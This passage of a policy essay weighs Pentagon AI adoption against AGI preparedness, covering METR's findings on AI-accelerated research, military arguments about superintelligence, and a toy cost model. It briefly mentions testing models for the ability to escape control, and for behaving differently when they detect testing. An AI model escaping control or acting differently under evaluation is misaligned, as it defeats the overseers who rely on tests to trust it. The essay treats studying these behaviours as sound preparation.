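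The episode also fits Danzig's description of progress as spiky. The large gain was in one field, and it was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Danzig had singled out this field nine months earlier and warned that a lead in it would not last. GPT-5.5, released the same spring, was only about four months of ordinary progress behind.

The companies in Project Glasswing coped largely by adopting AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Its engineers needed access to the models and enough skill to use them, and a committee on AGI would not have helped them.

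They had a head start, though, because Anthropic, a private company, had planned ahead by testing the model before release and deciding to restrict it. A military cannot adopt a model that its maker will not sell, and Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon two months earlier. A defense department that relied on adoption alone would have been depending on Anthropic's caution, and the next company to build such a model may be less careful or may be Chinese.

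The evidence about Project Glasswing comes from technology companies, which can often fix their products within days. Much military software is older and harder to change, so the same head start would probably have helped the Pentagon less.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The second event of 2026 was a speedup in AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

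The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

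If AI progress is twice as fast as before, a military tool that takes 24 months to get through the budget cycle arrives after as much progress as used to take 48 months. At 1.4 times the old pace, the equivalent is 34 months, and at 2.9 times it is 70 months.

No single model made a sudden jump in this case, and a department could fall far behind without one. This is close to what Danzig meant by a continuous revolution, but his advice assumes that officials can keep up by making decisions month by month. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reached a similar figure and stressed that METR had found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Extrapolations like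 these often fail, as the protein example shows in the other direction. Still, Lindsay's estimate of approximately zero is much harder to defend after METR's finding than it was a year earlier.

Adoption would not have revealed any of this in time. Hegseth's 30-day period starts only when a model is released publicly, while METR examined models before release. In April, Sarma and colleagues had recommended that companies monitor how much AI speeds up AI research, because they considered it the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump. In this case METR, a nonprofit, did the monitoring with the company's permission.

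Even this warning came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November but covered the models of mid-July, almost four months earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A warning such as METR's finding helps a military prepare only if its planning office acts on it. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed one remarkable milestone after another, and that no single one has changed policy very much.

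### Would greater intelligence win a war?

The best reply to Mitre and Predd is that even a huge lead in intelligence might not help much in war. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House, the university's center for global affairs. He asks what a military could do with AGI, without trying to predict whether it will arrive.

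Weisiger first argues that a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. If a general chooses among three river crossings by rolling a die, even the most intelligent opponent will guess right only one time in three. His historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. French and British generals could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner, though many people remember the conquest as a triumph of strategy. AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

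AGI would also be fast. The die helps less against speed, because once the troops start to move, a quick opponent can see where they are going and respond. Weisiger answers that enemies adapt to fast weapons too. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to more jammers and nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that an army run by AGI would depend on how fast its factories could replace losses. Nuclear weapons would still deter such an army from attacking a nuclear power's vital interests.

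In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike would require an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out a nuclear attack. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon sees no reason why they could not bring in a small nuclear device. He also complains that some writers assume AGI can do anything physics allows, which makes every defense useless and leaves nothing to discuss.

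Weisiger's argument is persuasive about a "wonder weapon" that defeats a nuclear-armed rival. The Iran war supports it too, since American AI helped to strike thousands of targets and Iran went on fighting. But his argument is weaker on cyberattacks, which he calls the most plausible exception. He says critical systems are protected by air gaps, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and that AGI would have no reliable way across. Yet the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged machines at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. The railways and ports that an army needs often have no air gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after Weisiger's article was published.

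Weisiger and Fearon mainly oppose a panicked race to build AGI first and attacks on rivals who seem to be winning. Neither opposes planning. Fearon thinks the first two of Mitre and Predd's five problems are too unlikely to justify an arms race, but he thinks the danger from nonexperts, and to some extent instability, deserves more attention. Weisiger adds that militaries could get many of the benefits of AI's speed long before AGI, which is a good argument for adoption. Horowitz edited the collection with Mitre and Predd the same month his essay with Kahn appeared, so he evidently thought AGI was worth studying.

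Another contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that instability could matter even if Fearon is right about the weapons, because leaders act on what they believe. If China's leaders became convinced that an American company was about to make their nuclear missiles useless, they might attack its data centers, even if no such breakthrough was possible. American leaders could make the same mistake about a Chinese company. Good intelligence on what the company had actually built might correct them in time, but putting more AI into American supply depots wouldn't help.

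## Can the same effort serve adoption and AGI preparation?

Tracking a rival's AI project and running a supply depot with AI both require secure computers and people with security clearances who understand machine learning. Danzig, who wants officials to put today's AI first, expects the expertise they gain to help with whatever comes later. If he is right, adoption and AGI preparation compete only in part, because some of the same work would serve both.

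### If thinking becomes cheap

Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineering officer who has built and deployed more than 60 software applications for the service, argued for work that serves both adoption and AGI preparation in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He describes developing a new weapon as a series of steps in which someone notices a problem in battle and has an idea, researchers check the science, engineers build a prototype, testers find out whether it works, and factories mass-produce it. Today, skilled thinking is the hardest input to find at every step. If AGI made it abundant, the limits would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and data links from the battlefield.

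For example, suppose a new drone takes 24 months, with 12 for design, 6 for testing and 6 for setting up the factory. If AGI makes design ten times faster, the project still takes about 13 months, because the other steps take as long as before. Better test ranges and factories that halved those steps would save 6 months with or without AGI. That is a quarter of the project's length today, but almost half of its length with AGI.

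Lavelle wants the Pentagon to order cheap, short-lived weapons steadily and in large numbers, so that companies have a reason to build factories that can switch between designs. He would move money from maintaining equipment to producing it. He also wants more laboratories and test ranges, and satellite links that could send all the data from a two-week submarine mission to an American data center in seconds.

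Much of this would be useful even if AGI never arrived. An army that wants to add terminal guidance to its drones needs factories that can change a design quickly. Data from the field would also help developers notice when an image-recognition algorithm has become less accurate.

Lavelle's plan would be expensive, though, and nobody knows what AGI would design. A plant that can switch between ten kinds of small drone may be unable to make an underwater sensor. The plan would also make one of the critics' favorite uses of AI less valuable, because an army that replaces its drones every few months has little need for software that predicts which parts will wear out.

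The argument works better for physical weapons than for software. AI can find software flaws without a factory, as Claude Mythos Preview did in operating systems, so a country could build every test range Lavelle wants and still lose its power grid to a cyberattack.

### Steady adoption as a hedge

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

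| Camp | What they expect | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI is imminent, and the first country to get it will keep a lasting lead | Go all-out for AGI, even if that means scrapping a new fighter or submarine |
| Marathoners | AI spreads through one sector after another, without AGI by 2030 or possibly ever | Adopt AI sector by sector and control costs |
| Skeptics | AGI is decades away, if it comes at all | Buy more ships and long-range weapons, and use AI only where the benefits are indisputable |

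Webster recommends the marathoners' approach for now. If the sprinters are wrong, the United States could waste hundreds of billions of dollars while China secures its industrial lead, and if the skeptics are wrong, the United States would have to rush to catch up. He calls steady adoption a "natural hedge" because Washington can do more or less of it as events require.

This hedge works only if the military can speed up in time. A company can rent more computing power within days, but a new Pentagon program may have to wait about two years for its own funding. Webster warns the skeptics that it takes time to recognize how far AI has progressed. Those who plan for a marathon have the same problem, and may lose a year before they see that they should be sprinting.

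Webster also wrote in August 2025 that AGI seemed unlikely in the near term. METR has since found that AI is speeding up AI research, which makes this harder to assume.

The two approaches need different hardware, too. Marathoners would build smaller data centers near the people who use AI, which would suit Maven but not the training of a giant model. Webster says marathoners could also lay the groundwork for a huge government AGI campus. That would improve the hedge, but it would be an extra cost on top of adoption.

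His sprinters want to win a race to AGI. Nobody has to cancel a submarine to write an emergency plan.

### Protect, promote, prepare

Mark Beall expects AGI much sooner than Webster does, but he also wants the military to adopt AI quickly. A former Pentagon official, he is president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk from May of that year, said the country had perhaps 1,000 days to get ready. His program has three parts:

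- **Protect.** Tighten export controls, improve security at AI companies and make power grids and banks harder to attack. Fund research on keeping AI under control at the level of the Manhattan Project.
- **Promote.** Remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from troops and intelligence staff, build power plants and data centers, and sell American AI to allies.
- **Prepare.** Test models in secret for their ability to make weapons or escape control, watch for foreign AGI programs and seek a treaty with China. As a last resort, have a plan to nationalize AI development.

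Beall explained the reasoning to the House's special committee on China in June 2025, saying that America was in two races. One is the familiar competition with China for commercial and military advantage, which he thinks America can win by adopting AI. The other is the race toward superintelligence. He thinks countries can only survive that race, not win it, so he wanted talks with Beijing.

The program shows that someone can consistently want both adoption and preparation, but not that a department can afford both. One part of it, research on the scale of the original Manhattan Project, would cost more than twice the Pentagon's 2027 request for existing AI, narrowly counted. Another, a group that watches for foreign AGI programs, would cost a tiny fraction of that.

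Some of the parts could also conflict. If officials remove barriers to adoption by cutting tests, they will have fewer people to check whether a model can escape control. Selling AI systems to more countries gives China more places to steal them from, although Beall wants security conditions on such sales.

Beall's deadline makes the competition for staff worse. A thousand days from the talk falls in February 2028, about seven months before fiscal 2029 begins. If he is right about the timing, the Pentagon would have to do much of the preparing with the people and money it already has.

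### Use the tools, keep the brigades

Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, worries about a more drastic kind of adoption, in which the Pentagon redesigns its forces around AI. He is a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

His main example is the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s. The Army expected to fight with small nuclear weapons, so it replaced its regiments with battle groups that could spread out and survive a nuclear attack. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were too small for long fights. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. In the early 2000s, the Army spent tens of billions of dollars on a plan for new units built around automated and unmanned vehicles that never matured.

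Plummer would use AI now for intelligence and data analysis, logistics, training and administration. He wants Congress to create a multiyear fund to replace old computer systems that can't safely host advanced models. An independent team would have to try to break any AI before it helped choose or attack targets. Units would experiment with new tools in the field, and the services would put off reorganizing around AI until operators trusted it.

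The warning applies even more strongly to AGI, because an army that redesigned its brigades for AGI would be guessing what the technology could do, whereas the Pentomic Army organized itself around weapons that already existed. But Plummer's experiments would be useful preparation. Soldiers who try out new tools may discover uses that go well beyond speeding up an existing job by 30 percent, and the Army can learn from them without redesigning any brigades.

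Plummer wants adoption to accelerate only when the technology is "as reliable as possible". Danzig would recognize the weakness in this standard, because an official can always justify waiting by saying that a better version is coming. A commander needs a specific test that the tool must pass and a date for that test.

Less than three weeks after Plummer's article, Hegseth told the military in his Department of War strategy to reinvent its procedures as if today's AI had existed when it first designed them. The strategy goes further than Plummer wanted, but it does not order new kinds of brigades. A headquarters can undo a bad procedure in weeks, whereas the Army needed years to undo the Pentomic reorganization.

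### Sorting the measures

Lavelle, Beall and Plummer all propose measures that would help with both adoption and AGI preparation. The White House memorandum of June 2026 includes others, and Plummer's organization welcomed it in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

These measures serve both adoption and AGI preparation:

- **Secure computing.** In 2025, US Central Command acquired 28 advanced NVIDIA chips for secret work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the department with as much computing on classified networks, according to Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Commercial data centers had tens or hundreds of thousands. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants secure centers with at least 100,000. They could run Maven now and a much stronger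 model later.
- **Testing.** The memorandum calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The same staff and equipment could check a targeting tool or look for dangerous abilities in a new model.
- **Outside experts and training.** The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government and a curriculum that covers what the newest models can and can't do.
- **Better networks and factories.** Plummer's new computer systems and Lavelle's data links and flexible factories belong here.
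- **Simpler buying rules.** The Pentagon has to label its money as research, procurement or maintenance, but AI software involves all three at once. Mahmood says that this routinely delays purchases for months. A single fund could buy today's chatbots faster and would also help in an emergency.
- **Backups.** Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for making resilience and risk management central to AI strategy, and he has both existing and far more advanced systems in mind. For example, a headquarters that can still plan by hand is better protected against both a faulty update and a hostile AI.

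Other measures mainly serve one aim:

- **Adoption only.** Examples are fitting guidance modules to drones, connecting Maven to another supply database and showing clerks how to use GenAI.mil for their weekly reports.
- **Preparation only.** Examples are tracking foreign AGI projects, rehearsing a crisis, drafting the legal power to shut down a data center and negotiating Beall's treaty. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would require an assessment of a secure, department-led project to build AGI. The assessment would be cheap, but the project would not.

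The remaining measures compete for something scarce:

- **Specialists.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, by Mahmood's account. Its job includes both security guidance, which agencies need before they adopt AI agents, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.
- **Computing capacity.** If the Pentagon trained a giant model of its own, it would tie up chips that could run existing tools.
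- **Leaders' time.** The deputy secretary has both the AGI committee's quarterly meetings and the monthly reports on Hegseth's pace-setting projects to deal with. If every session lasted two hours, the committee would take 8 hours of his year and the projects 24.

Adoption and AGI preparation can compete for the same resource even when it serves both. Secure chips will help with both over their lifetime, but if analysts keep all 28 of Central Command's chips busy, a team that wants to study a dangerous new model has to wait. Buying more chips eases this shortage, which remains if the existing ones are just labeled "dual-use".

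### The conflict over testers

The best-documented conflict is over the people who test AI. Hegseth's order of May 2025 left the department's independent testing office with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's audit of the results, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO also asked Congress to consider whether the office needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programs.

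Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models adds to the demand for testers. Suppose the eight vendors release 32 models a year and testing one model for one use takes three people one month. Testing every model for one use would take eight full-time people, and testing them all for five uses would take 40. The office has 46 people for all its work, including aircraft, ships and missiles. Other offices do some of the AI testing, which reduces this office's burden, but they are short of staff too.

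Studying whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested would prepare the military for more powerful AI and help it decide how far to trust the models it already has. Testers rushing to finish this month's release can't also spend six months on such a study, so rushed deployment takes them away from work that serves both adoption and AGI preparation.

Ending AGI preparation would free up little of testers' time, because there is no public evidence that it has taken many of them from other work. Relaxing the 30-day rule for targeting, while keeping it for office work, would free up more.

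The lasting solution is more testers. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centers because the Pentagon now relies on companies' own test results. They point out that Trump's memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI without saying which office should check for it. Nguyen and Horowitz, in their Council on Foreign Relations article about the memorandum, likewise say that the standard's value depends on the means of verifying that AI meets it.

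More hiring would make the shortage slightly worse at first. New engineers would have to wait for clearances, and experienced testers would have to take time away from their own work to train them.

### A simple model of the choice

When adoption and preparation compete, a small model with illustrative numbers can show which assumptions matter. A unit of effort might be a year's work by a small team. A unit spent on adoption is worth 1. An unprepared military would lose 1,000 from a jump in AI. A unit spent on preparation cuts that loss by 2 percent, or 20, but only if the jump happens.

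If the chance of a jump is *p*, the unit of preparation is worth 20*p* on average. It beats adoption if 20*p* is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 5 percent.

Adoption may also help the military cope with a jump, for example because its staff know how to use AI. If a unit of adoption cuts the loss by 0.5 percent, or 5, it is worth 1 + 5*p*, and preparation is worth more only if *p* is above 1/15, or about 6.7 percent. This example puts numbers on Danzig's argument. Preparation would never be worth more if adoption cut the loss by as much as preparation does.

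Suppose that bottlenecks, such as slow security approvals, reduce the value of an extra unit of adoption to 0.2, and that adoption no longer helps with a jump. Preparation is then the better choice if *p* is above 1 percent.

| Assumption | Value of adoption | Value of preparation | Preparation wins if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 20*p* | 5% |
| Adoption also cuts the loss by 0.5% | 1 + 5*p* | 20*p* | 6.7% |
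| Bottlenecks, without that overlap | 0.2 | 20*p* | 1% |
| Bottlenecks, with that overlap | 0.2 + 5*p* | 20*p* | 1.3% |

The bottlenecks matter much more than the overlap. Criticism that the Pentagon is terrible at adopting AI may therefore strengthen the case for AGI preparation, because it implies that extra effort on adoption achieves little. But if the same bottleneck also cuts the value of preparation to a fifth, as a shortage of testers easily could, the threshold goes back to 5 percent.

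Removing the bottleneck may be better. If one unit spent on hiring testers raises the value of each of five later units of adoption from 0.2 to 1, it adds 4 in total. That is more than a unit of preparation is worth unless the chance of a jump is above 20 percent.

In the model, a measure that serves both aims is worth choosing only if it serves each well enough. Suppose a test range is 60 percent as good for adoption as a unit spent only on adoption, and 60 percent as good for preparation as a unit spent only on preparation. It is then worth 0.6 + 12*p*, which in the basic case makes it the best of the three options if *p* is between about 3.3 and 7.5 percent. People who put the chance at zero should still prefer to spend only on adoption, and those who put it at 30 percent should prefer to spend only on preparation. If the range were only 40 percent as good for each aim, it would never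 be the best choice.

### The first units of preparation

The first units of preparation are probably the most useful, although the model so far gives every unit the same value. Before anyone has prepared, a few lawyers and planners can find out which agency is in charge and whether it has the legal power to act, but the fifth team to study the same emergency will find much less that is new.

Suppose each unit cuts the loss by half as much as the one before, while adoption is always worth 1.

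| Unit of preparation | Cut in the loss | Loss avoided if a jump happens | Beats adoption if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20 | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.125% | 1.25 | 80% |

Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance of a jump should put two units into preparation and the rest into adoption. A sixth unit of preparation would not be worthwhile even if the jump were certain. So people who argue about whether AGI preparation is worthwhile in general may agree about the next unit, or disagree only because they are thinking of different units.

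Adoption can also have diminishing returns, since the last office to get a chatbot may have the least use for it. For some measures, the returns increase instead. A data link is worth little until most units have it, and a half-built secure data center is worth nothing.

### What the model leaves out

People and money can't always move from one job to the other, although the model assumes they can. Timing can change the result even more. An adopted tool may be useful every year. If it brings a benefit of 1 in each of five years, it is worth 5, and the basic threshold rises from 5 to 25 percent, where *p* is the chance of a jump at any time in those five years. Preparation also has to be finished before the jump. A testing center that opens a year too late doesn't help with preparation, though it could still help with adoption.

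The model also assumes that both activities are harmless. Adoption could make a jump more damaging, because a military that relies on AI everywhere gives a hostile system more ways in. If a unit of adoption added 0.5 percent to the loss instead of cutting it, preparation would be the better choice above 4 percent. Some kinds of preparation could be dangerous too. A crisis exercise is unlikely to frighten China, but a secret project to build AGI might, and a war that began over such a project could cause a loss far greater than the 1,000 in the model.
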